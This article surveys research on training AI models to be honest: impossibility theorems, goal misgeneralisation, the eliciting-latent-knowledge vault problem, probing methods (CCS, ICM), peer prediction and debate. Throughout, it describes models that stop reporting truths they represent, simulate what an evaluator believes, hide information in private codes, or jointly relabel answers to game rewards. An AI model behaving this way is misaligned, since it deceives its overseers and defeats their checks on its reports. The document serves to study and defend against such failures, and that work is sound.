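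In their theorem, Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all its answers are honest, so one predictable mistake by the engineer is enough to make every optimal agent dishonest. An optimal agent must copy her judgment on the code she predictably misjudges, but the proof doesn't determine how it will answer a new kind of question after training.

Replacing the engineer with automatic tests doesn't remove the problem, because tests can show that a program is broken but generally can't show that it works. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to judge Python functions under a reward with this limitation. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input, which earned *r* points if the function failed on it. Or it could answer "correct", which earned *b* points even when the function was broken, as if the tests had missed the bug. If a fraction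 *p* of the model's inputs expose the bug, the honest answer on a broken function earns *p* × *r* on average and the dishonest one earns *b*. One model started with *p* = 0.735, so if *b* is 1, *r* must exceed 1.36 for honesty to earn more.

They ran the same kind of experiment on logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse (fall to 20% or less) in any setting when *p* × *r* started above *b*, but it did collapse in most runs that started well below that threshold. In one of the logic tasks, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity, fitted before the reinforcement learning, could still recover the right answer after the collapse. The model apparently still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it, as one would expect from Theorem 5.1.

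The logic puzzles also allowed a better reward. A model can prove that a conclusion follows from the given facts, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does, and a program can check either kind of evidence. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with valid evidence, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. But few of the questions people most want to ask an AI system have answers that can be supported by evidence a program can check.

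### When the engineer makes no mistakes

Suppose every label is right. Friedl and colleagues first prove a general result, Lemma 1, about ambiguous training environments, in which the intended goal and another goal have the same optimal policies throughout training. Suppose also that in some new situation, every policy that is best for the other goal is very bad by the intended standard. Then a training strategy that may output any robustly capable agent may output one that performs perfectly in training and then pursues the wrong goal.

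For example, an agent might pursue the other goal perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is optimal for both that goal and the intended one. It therefore counts as robustly capable, and the strategy may output it. In the new situation, it still pursues the other goal and does very badly by the intended standard.

This failure is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. In one of the games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. On some levels the cheese is always in the same corner, so looking for the cheese and going to the corner work equally well. Every training method produced agents that did well on those levels. On levels with the cheese elsewhere, agents that missed it generally still reached the corner, although the reward had only ever been for finding cheese. The researchers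 could add levels like these to the training set and reward the right behaviour because they knew where the cheese was.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty by comparing the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. If her verdicts are right throughout training, the same policies are best for both goals. But the goals lead to different answers on any code outside the training set that she would judge wrongly. So a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator.

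In the engineer's case, the two models would not give different answers until after training, on something like the program in which two processes overwrite each other's data.

The proof still holds if her feedback contains unpredictable slips like the leap-year error. It requires only that, given what the model can observe, her most likely verdict always matches the most likely truth. Together, the two theorems cover every evaluator who is fallible outside the training set. Honesty earns less than dishonesty if she makes predictable mistakes in training, and otherwise it ties with simulating her.

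A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't break this tie. Suppose the model states the probability that a program is correct and receives the Brier score, with the engineer's label as the outcome. If her labels are always right on the training programs, the probability that a program is correct equals the probability that she will call it correct. The honest model and the simulator therefore both report the one number that the rule makes optimal, and they earn the same score.

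Friedl and colleagues make a related point about economic incentives. A scoring rule or a well-designed auction gives people with fixed aims a reason to reveal what they know, as long as someone pays them each time. Users of a finished chatbot don't reward it for each honest answer, so developers need training to shape the model's aims so that it stays honest without a reward.

### How much has been proved?

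Theorem 5.2 establishes that training with perfect labels may produce a simulator, so such labels don't guarantee an honest model. It doesn't establish how likely a simulator is, since it would hold whether a method produced one once in a million runs or every time. Developers who want to estimate that risk need other evidence.

The result also depends heavily on the condition that the strategy is "indifferent". Formally, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm might output either. If we assume it might output any capable agent, it quickly follows that it might output a simulator. The more informative part of the proof is that the simulator remains among the optimal agents however good the feedback is.

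Real training algorithms are biased toward some models over others, possibly toward whichever reporter is simpler or faster to compute. If somebody showed that an algorithm reliably chose the honest model from among the tied ones, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Read literally, the paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the theorem, because it omits the indifference condition and states that no feedback-based strategy depending only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

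Because indifference depends on what developers know, experiments could reduce it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether developers can predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments from its training alone. It compares more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on over 250 new environments. Reliable predictions would let developers rule out some of the agents that the theorem allows for, even if the training reward stayed the same.

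Observers can also use an agent's behaviour to predict some of what it will do later. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much they can predict when the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B to get as many good outcomes as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcomes, and 40% of the patients in training have healthy blood pressure. The system is then used on patients who all take a second drug that corrects their blood pressure. Two internal models of the world fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions about these patients.

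| Situation | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, according to both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The training data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond once the drug had corrected their blood pressure, and the two models differ on this. An observer who knows the system's exact goal therefore still can't predict its choice. The example adds a source of uncertainty to the one in Lemma 1, where the agent's beliefs could be accurate but its goal was unknown.

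With different data, the observer could predict the choice. Suppose 90% of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, and B worked for all of them while A worked for half. Even if A worked for every remaining patient and B for none, B would succeed in 90% of cases and A in 55%. An agent with accurate beliefs about the training data would have to choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the choice is predictable under a general condition of this kind, which is easier to satisfy when the new situation was common in training. The questions on which an honest model and a simulator disagree are absent from training by assumption, so a record of good answers is least informative about those questions.

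### Why greater capability doesn't settle it

Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones when its observations are enough to settle the question (Theorem 4.1). The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have an almost accurate model of what causes what if it performs almost optimally under a wide range of changed circumstances. When the observations determine the answer, a perfectly accurate model gives the true answer a probability of 1, so an almost accurate one gives it more than one half, and the agent's best guess is true.

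A program's code normally determines whether it works, so a capable enough model that reads the code would always know. The football referee with 99% reliable linesmen doesn't meet the condition, because he sometimes doesn't get the information he needs.

This supports rewarding true answers, since doing so also rewards honesty in a very capable model. But the theorem establishes which policies are honest, not which policy training will produce. The simulator can be just as capable as the honest model and hold the same accurate beliefs. It can recognise that the two processes will overwrite each other's data and still answer "correct", because that is what the engineer would answer. Friedl and colleagues use an agent with an accurate model of the world to prove their impossibility result.

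Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also depend on technical assumptions that the impossibility result doesn't need. One is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its own reward. That may be reasonable while someone is marking test questions, but it fails in the vault once people act on the reporter's answers, and for a chatbot whose advice people follow.

The blog post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) disputes that the difficulty lies in the model's goal. On its account, the simulator is a reporter that has learned to reason about the footage for itself, much as a person would, instead of looking up what the predictor has worked out. It isn't trying to please anyone, and it fails on hard questions because it can't answer them. A reporter that reasons unlike a human could fail in the same way if it doesn't use the predictor's knowledge.

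On this view, whether the failure counts as dishonesty depends on what "the model" refers to. The reporter alone may be giving its best guess, which would make its answer honest but false. The predictor and reporter together contain the information that the diamond is gone, yet report that it is safe. The remedy also differs between the two accounts. Developers need to change the reporter's goal if that goal is wrong, or make the reporter use the predictor if it reasons alone. On either account, correct labels on easy questions don't distinguish the reporter developers want from the one they don't.

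### When the model doesn't share the evaluator's concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question is about something the model also represents. That isn't guaranteed in the vault example, where the evaluator thinks about a diamond but the predictor may represent the contents of points in space. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe "ontology mismatches" of this kind among the features that make the problem especially hard.

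Christiano and colleagues illustrate what an honest answer could mean in such a case. Suppose people believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI system has learned about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. If the guests caught flu, the system should answer yes, because whatever people have been calling miasma was present. If someone poisoned them, it should answer no, even though the outbreak looks the same. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague. They restrict the problem to questions with unambiguous answers.

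Assuming shared variables doesn't weaken the impossibility result much, because honest and dishonest answers already earn the same reward in the easier case, where the model and evaluator have the same concepts. The assumption matters more for Theorem 4.1, because without shared variables a model could have an excellent understanding of the world but no single belief that corresponds to the question.

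### What else could training use?

Developers who don't want to rely on training to favour the honest model would need one of two things to rule out the simulator: labels for questions on which the two models disagree, or information about how a model arrives at its answers. The problem assumes they don't have those labels, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that using information beyond behaviour "seems necessary". In the vault example, developers would look at how the reporter uses the predictor. More generally, they could train on a model's internal activity.

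"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests penalising a reporter for relying on the predicted footage, which the predictor produces last. An honest reporter could find the diamond's location earlier in the calculation, while a dishonest one that reports what a viewer would believe seems to need the finished footage. But a thief might first hack the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and only then decide whether to steal it. A dishonest reporter can then work out what the viewer will believe from the hack alone, before the thief decides whether to take the diamond.

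The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, then invited other ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families, with a counterexample to each. One proposal uses a series of cases in which a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster and faster, until the change falls between two frames. The honest reporter's answer stays the same, while the simulator's suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

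Other entrants wanted to reward the reporter when a second AI system could use its answers to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the vault should help more with that than a description of what a viewer would believe. But the reporter could answer questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, in a private code that the second system learns to read. Its answers would then carry a lot of information without being honest.

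The Alignment Research Center gave 32 of the proposals prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for overcoming all the counterexamples it had already published. Some of the new counterexamples require additional pessimistic assumptions about how the predictor works, so a proposal that fails in the worst case might still succeed with a real model. When the original vault report appeared in 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

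## Does rewarding consistency or agreement pick out the truth?

Correct labels on easy questions give the honest model and the evaluation simulator the same reward, and nobody has correct labels for the hard questions. Some researchers have therefore looked for a training signal that needs no labels. One candidate is consistency. If "cats are mammals" is true, its negation is false, so true answers never contradict each other. Another is agreement, since two models whose answers both carry some information about the truth should agree more often than they would by chance. But false answers can also be consistent, and models can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

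### Reading answers from a model's activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). This method searches for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads a text, without using the model's output. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only a *probe*, a small formula that turns activations into a probability.

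The method takes yes-or-no questions without their answers and turns each one into a *contrast pair* of texts. For "Are cats mammals?", *x*⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and *x*⁻ is the question followed by "No". The language model processes both texts. If it has learned the answer, its activations may differ between them in a way that reflects which text is true.

They will also differ because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the adjusted activations φ(*x*), adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

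*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[θ · φ(*x*) + *b*]).

Training chooses the weights θ and the constant *b*, with the aim that *p*(*x*) should be the probability that the text is true. It minimises the average, over all questions, of the sum of two terms:

- consistency: [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²
- confidence: min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, but the confidence term would then be 0.25. The confidence term is zero if the probe calls both texts false by giving each a probability of 0, but the consistency term is then 1. The sum is zero only if one text gets 1 and the other gets 0.

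Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For UnifiedQA, one of the models, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations apparently still carried information that its answers no longer reflected.

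### Why every labelling can score perfectly

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the two conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Their Theorem 1 covers any feature *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as the right answer or whether the question mentions an animal.

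The proof is a substitution. For each question *q*, let *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). The consistency term becomes

[*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0.

The confidence term is min{*h*(*q*), 1 − *h*(*q*)}², which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is always 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to every question is *h*(*q*).

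The table shows the probabilities *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻) that three such probes give for four questions.

| Question | Probe for the truth | Probe for a misinformed person's opinion | Probe for "mentions an animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 7 × 8 equal to 54? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Does ice float on water? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
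| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 labellings, and a probe can produce any of them with zero loss. Adding questions doesn't help, since a thousand questions allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, also with zero loss. The second probe in the table is an evaluation simulator, so the vault problem arises even when training uses no labels.

One of the 16 labellings answers "yes" to everything, which a probe could do just by detecting the final word. Burns and colleagues rule this labelling out through their data preparation rather than the loss, by subtracting each group's average from its inputs. The average input to the probe is then the same for both groups of texts, so no linear probe can rate every "Yes" text above 0.5 and every "No" text below it.

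Another labelling reverses the truth. Replacing every *p* with 1 − *p* turns each "yes" into a "no". The consistency term stays the same, because [(1 − *p*(*x*⁺)) − *p*(*x*⁻)]² equals the original square. So does the confidence term, as long as the two probabilities add up to 1. Burns and colleagues recognised that their loss doesn't determine which side means "yes", and they reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle settle this, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are. But a misinformed person's beliefs can follow that rule too, so it would rule out the reversed truth but not the simulator.

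Theorem 1 uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which a real probe never quite reaches. Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. A probe might give 0.9 and 0.1 for the question about cats, so that it answers "yes" with a loss of 0.01. Subtracting each number from 1 changes the answer to "no" and leaves the loss at 0.01. Doing this only for the questions where the probe's answer differs from any chosen labelling produces a new probe that gives the chosen answers with the same loss as the old one. For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low numbers. Under the original loss, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a confidence term of 0.04, while subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which have a confidence term of 0.01.

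Neither theorem shows that training will find a particular bad probe. The proofs let a probe assign any numbers to texts, but CCS uses a linear formula, which may not be able to read the feature from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues could therefore still be right that truth usually stands out. If so, the reason is inductive bias, which comes from the model's activations and the choice of probe. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed experimentally that CCS can pick up a random word or a character's opinion instead of the right answer. They also point out that, in the original experiments, a simpler method that takes the direction in which the paired activations vary most was 97–98% as effective as CCS without using its loss.

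### Labels that predict one another

A stricter consistency requirement might leave fewer ties. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) requires labels to be predictable from one another as well as free of contradictions. Its method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, and searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model's predictions. The model is then trained on those labels.

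Let *D* be a set of examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ. The score to maximise is

*U*(*D*) = α × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*).

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. To compute it, the researchers show the model all the labelled examples except one and record the probability it gives to the left-out example's label. They repeat this for each example and add the logarithms of the probabilities. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked correct. The weight α usually starts at 50.

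Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The probabilities in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic. *I*(*D*) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for the four statements | Probability of each label, given the others | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | *U* |
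|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

CCS would give the first three labellings the same score. ICM ranks them differently because the model has learned something about what "harmless" means and assigns a low probability to someone condemning lying but approving of cheating. ICM's weakness shows in the last row, where using the same label throughout wins because that label is very easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small at this weight. Wen and colleagues found that maximising *U* alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

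An exhaustive search would be impossible, since 2,560 examples allow 2²⁵⁶⁰ labellings. The search instead begins with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradiction by trying the consistent alternatives. It keeps the result if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by an amount *d*, it keeps the result with probability e^(−*d*/*T*). The "temperature" *T* drops from 10 towards 0.01, so the search becomes less likely to accept a step that lowers *U*.

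The main tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The reference labels in the table are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, which is a set of paired chatbot responses. For Alpaca, the labels are one person's judgement of which response is better.

| Task | Accuracy after training on reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
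| TruthfulQA: spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, then used that reward model to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the chatbot scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

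Two of these results are evidence that ICM does more than find what people would say. Human annotators identified the author's sex in only 60% of cases, so a model that imitated them could not have reached 80%. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong, yet the labels that the model found most coherent were mostly true. In both cases, however, the model's pretraining data included plenty of text from which it could learn the right answers. The data contain corrections of popular misconceptions, but not of mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

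### What coherence leaves open

Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which exactly one, always the preferred poem, contained the word "sun". The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Labels based on the sun would have been coherent, since they contain no contradictions and a model that saw enough of them could presumably work out the rule and predict the rest. But labels that favor the longer poem, or the one *without* the sun, would be coherent in the same way. Nothing in the objective singles out this person's taste, and the model's own idea of a good poem has no particular connection with the sun.

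Mutual predictability depends only on how confidently the model infers each label, so two contradiction-free labellings earn the same score whenever their log-probabilities add up to the same total. Suppose a model labels 100 claims and can infer each label with probability 0.95 if the labels follow the truth. Those labels score 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1. Labels that follow what a typical evaluator would say earn the same score if the model can infer them equally well, and a higher score of −3.0 if it can infer each one with probability 0.97. An exact tie would be a coincidence, unlike the ties in CCS, which hold for every labelling. But ranking labellings by how well the model can predict them amounts to preferring simple ones, and these aren't guaranteed to be true.

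Reversing every true and false label gives exactly the same score only if the task description is neutral. If the labels are meaningless symbols and the model treats them alike, swapping them throughout changes none of the probabilities. Words such as "true" and "harmless" break the symmetry because the model has already learned what they mean. When Wen and colleagues started the search with all-wrong labels in one test on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. It might have collapsed if the reversed labelling had scored equally well.

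### Paying models to agree

Agreement between separate models might provide information that a single model's coherence doesn't. Since well before language models, economists have studied the similar problem of how to pay people for honest reviews or judgements when nobody can check them. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which scores each person's report by comparing it with someone else's.

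Suppose two models judge whether programs work. Half the programs do, and each model's private judgement is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The obvious scheme gives each model 1 point whenever their reports match. Two honest models match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If only one switches to always reporting "it works", the match rate drops to 0.5, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always report "it works", they match every time and earn 1 point per program. This is also an equilibrium, and it earns more than honesty even though the reports contain no information about which programs work.

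Honesty may not be an equilibrium if most programs work. Suppose 90% do. A model that finds a fault should still expect its peer to say "it works" with probability 0.62, so it does better by saying the same. Miller and colleagues solved this by treating each report as a forecast of the peer's report and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. Reporting a fault counts as forecasting a 38% chance that the peer will report one too, and reporting no fault counts as forecasting a 22% chance. Under the Brier score, a model that has found a fault expects −0.237 if it says so and −0.265 if it doesn't, given an honest peer. The designer has to know the forecast percentages in advance, and the scheme still has an uninformative equilibrium. If both models always say "it works", they each earn −0.047, compared with an average of −0.187 for honesty.

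Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes the need for advance knowledge by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what percentage of people will give each answer? The main part of the score is

log(actual frequency of your answer / geometric mean of its predicted frequencies).

The score favours answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of people choose an answer and the average prediction was 25%, everyone who chose it earns ln(40/25) = 0.47. An answer that 60% choose when people predicted 70% earns −0.15. A person who sincerely holds an opinion has some evidence that others hold it too, so she should expect those who disagree with her to underestimate its popularity. She should therefore expect her own answer to score best. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If everyone else is honest, honesty is strictly the best strategy.

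Truth-telling isn't the only equilibrium, though. Suppose everyone swaps "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions. The frequencies swap too, and everyone's score stays the same. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) calls this a *permutation* strategy profile, in which all participants apply the same relabelling.

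### Why relabelled answers earn the same

Later mechanisms deal with the uninformative equilibrium by giving participants several tasks and subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's scheme, two models earn 1 point if their reports on the same program match, and lose 1 point if one model's report on a second program matches the other's report on a third. If half the programs in the example work, the average scores are as follows.

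| The two models' strategies | Payment for matching | Payment after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "it works" | 1.00 | 0 |
| One honest, one always says "it works" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one reverses every answer | 0.32 | −0.18 |

The constant answer now earns nothing, but joint reversal still ties with honesty. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, describe this as a limit of every peer prediction mechanism without outside access to the truth. If all participants call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", their reports have the same statistical pattern as honest ones. With *L* possible labels there are *L*! such relabellings (120 for five labels), including honesty itself. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*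 (2020) gives a mechanism in which these relabellings tie with honesty and every other strategy earns less.

Honesty can still be the strict best reply to other honest participants, as the last row of the table shows. Witt and colleagues calculate how many dishonest participants this can withstand. If a share λ of participants reverse their answers, an honest participant in the example earns 0.36 × (1 − 2λ) more than a reverser. The difference is 0.18 when a quarter of the participants reverse, zero when half do, and −0.18 when three quarters do. The result requires an honest majority. It also requires matching answers to occur together more often than chance, and differing answers less often. With two labels, this second condition is met if each participant is right more than half the time.

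Without such a condition, even a single participant who reverses every answer may lose nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced a more flexible scheme, Correlated Agreement, which first measures which pairs of answers tend to occur together and then rewards those pairs. Witt and colleagues give an example in which one participant reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 on six tasks and another reverses these to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Because a 1 from the first tends to occur with a 0 from the second, the scheme rewards that pattern, and the second participant earns 0.5, the same as for truthful answers. In their experiment with *federated learning*, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, one of five participants reversed its updates. This participant damaged the shared model and still received the full reward under Correlated Agreement,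 but not under the scheme that rewards only matching answers.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) proves that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a model's judgements are right 80% of the time in one world, while in another the same judgements are reversed and so are right 20% of the time. A model that reverses its answers in the first world produces the same data as an honest model in the second. A reward rule that made honesty strictly best in both worlds would have to reward those data both less and more than their reversal, which is impossible. Honesty can therefore be strictly best only if the designer can rule out one of the worlds beforehand. According to the paper, the earlier strict mechanisms all do this through their assumptions.

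A more general approach rewards participants according to *mutual information*, a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about another. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) require the measure to have two properties. It must be zero when the reports are independent, and it must never rise when a participant garbles her reports, meaning that she replaces them with some possibly random function of what she observed. The second property makes honesty at least weakly optimal. Garbling lowers the reward only if it changes what one could infer about the other participant from the report. Consistently reversing the answers preserves all the information, so it earns the same reward as honesty.

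The payments also have to work with a limited number of tasks. Aznag and colleagues prove that any such scheme using a fixed number of three or fewer shared tasks can only pay zero. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, exactly one measure works, apart from rescaling. It is the determinant of a two-by-two table of how often each possible pair of reports occurs, which is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other.

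### Peer prediction for language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant to language models without retraining them or supplying correct answers. One model answers questions, and three others with about 7 billion parameters each judge whether the answers are correct. Each judge is rewarded for how much information its verdicts carry about the other judges' verdicts, and adjusts its probabilities of saying "correct" or "incorrect" over ten rounds. The majority verdict then guides the answering model.

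In the earlier example, the table for two honest judges has 0.34 in both places where they match and 0.16 in both places where they differ, so its determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If one judge reverses every verdict, the determinant is −0.09. Chen and colleagues multiply the determinants from two separate batches of tasks, which removes the minus sign, so the reverser earns the same as an honest judge. Honesty is therefore only a weak equilibrium. They prove that every deviation lowers a judge's reward except a permutation of the truth. They also prove that the judges converge to a single truthful equilibrium, but they assume that each judge's behaviour stays close to a truthful reference policy, and it is this assumption that favours honesty over its reversal.

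Accuracy improved on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, the majority verdict was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0%. On the much harder GPQA, its accuracy was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The three judges started with MMLU accuracies of 42%, 46% and 63%, and all ended at 68–69%. These gains show that agreement can combine the knowledge of models that are already trying to answer correctly, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the judges start out dishonest.

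Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did include deceptive models. Their method gives models three roles. An *expert*, which can be quite weak, predicts the answer of a *target* model, first without help and then after reading the answer of a *source* model. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln 2.5 = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Participants take turns as source and target.

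Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. The first part of the proof considers one source that gives false answers while everyone else is honest and the expert treats all the answers as honest. The source's expected loss measures how much its false answers distort the expert's forecasts, and is zero only if the false answer would lead to the same forecast as the honest one. The second part compares honesty with other equilibria, where the expert may have learned to interpret the answers differently. The payoff there is the mutual information between answers, which a one-to-one relabelling doesn't change, so honesty may not be the only equilibrium with the highest expected payoff.

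A second theorem doesn't assume shared beliefs, but it needs many experts and participants whose beliefs come from the same distribution. It guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, in which someone who deviates might still gain a small amount ε.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth the size of the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost. It also worked better than using a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly.

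Surprisingly, weak experts often did better than strong ones in peer prediction. A direct grader did worse than chance against deceptive models 5–20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked with experts more than 100 times smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone relies more on the witness than one who can, so an honest witness helps that juror more and a lying witness does more harm.

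The scores are still a noisy measure of honesty. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The honest majority matters here too. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. In every mix, a much smaller expert still gave participants a reason, on average, to switch to honesty. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

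Their theorems also define dishonesty narrowly, as applying a fixed transformation to the model's own answer. An evaluation simulator instead draws on its knowledge of what people believe, which its own answer to the question may not reveal. Suppose the two models that judge programs both report what a human evaluator would say. If she approves half the programs and each model predicts her verdict correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, their reports match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. After subtracting chance agreement, they earn 0.32, compared with 0.18 for reporting their own judgements. The theorem about garbling doesn't rule this out, because the models are now reporting on a different subject, on which they happen to agree more. Language models trained on much the same text may well agree more often about popular opinion than about the truth.

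## Is honesty the only winning strategy in a debate?

Peer prediction rewards models for agreeing, so models that share a habit or a mistake can earn as much as honest ones. Debate instead rewards one model for exposing flaws in another's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei first proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

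Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about passports, but she can follow the exchange. She hears one line of argument rather than everything about both places, on the assumption that each debater chooses its strongest point.

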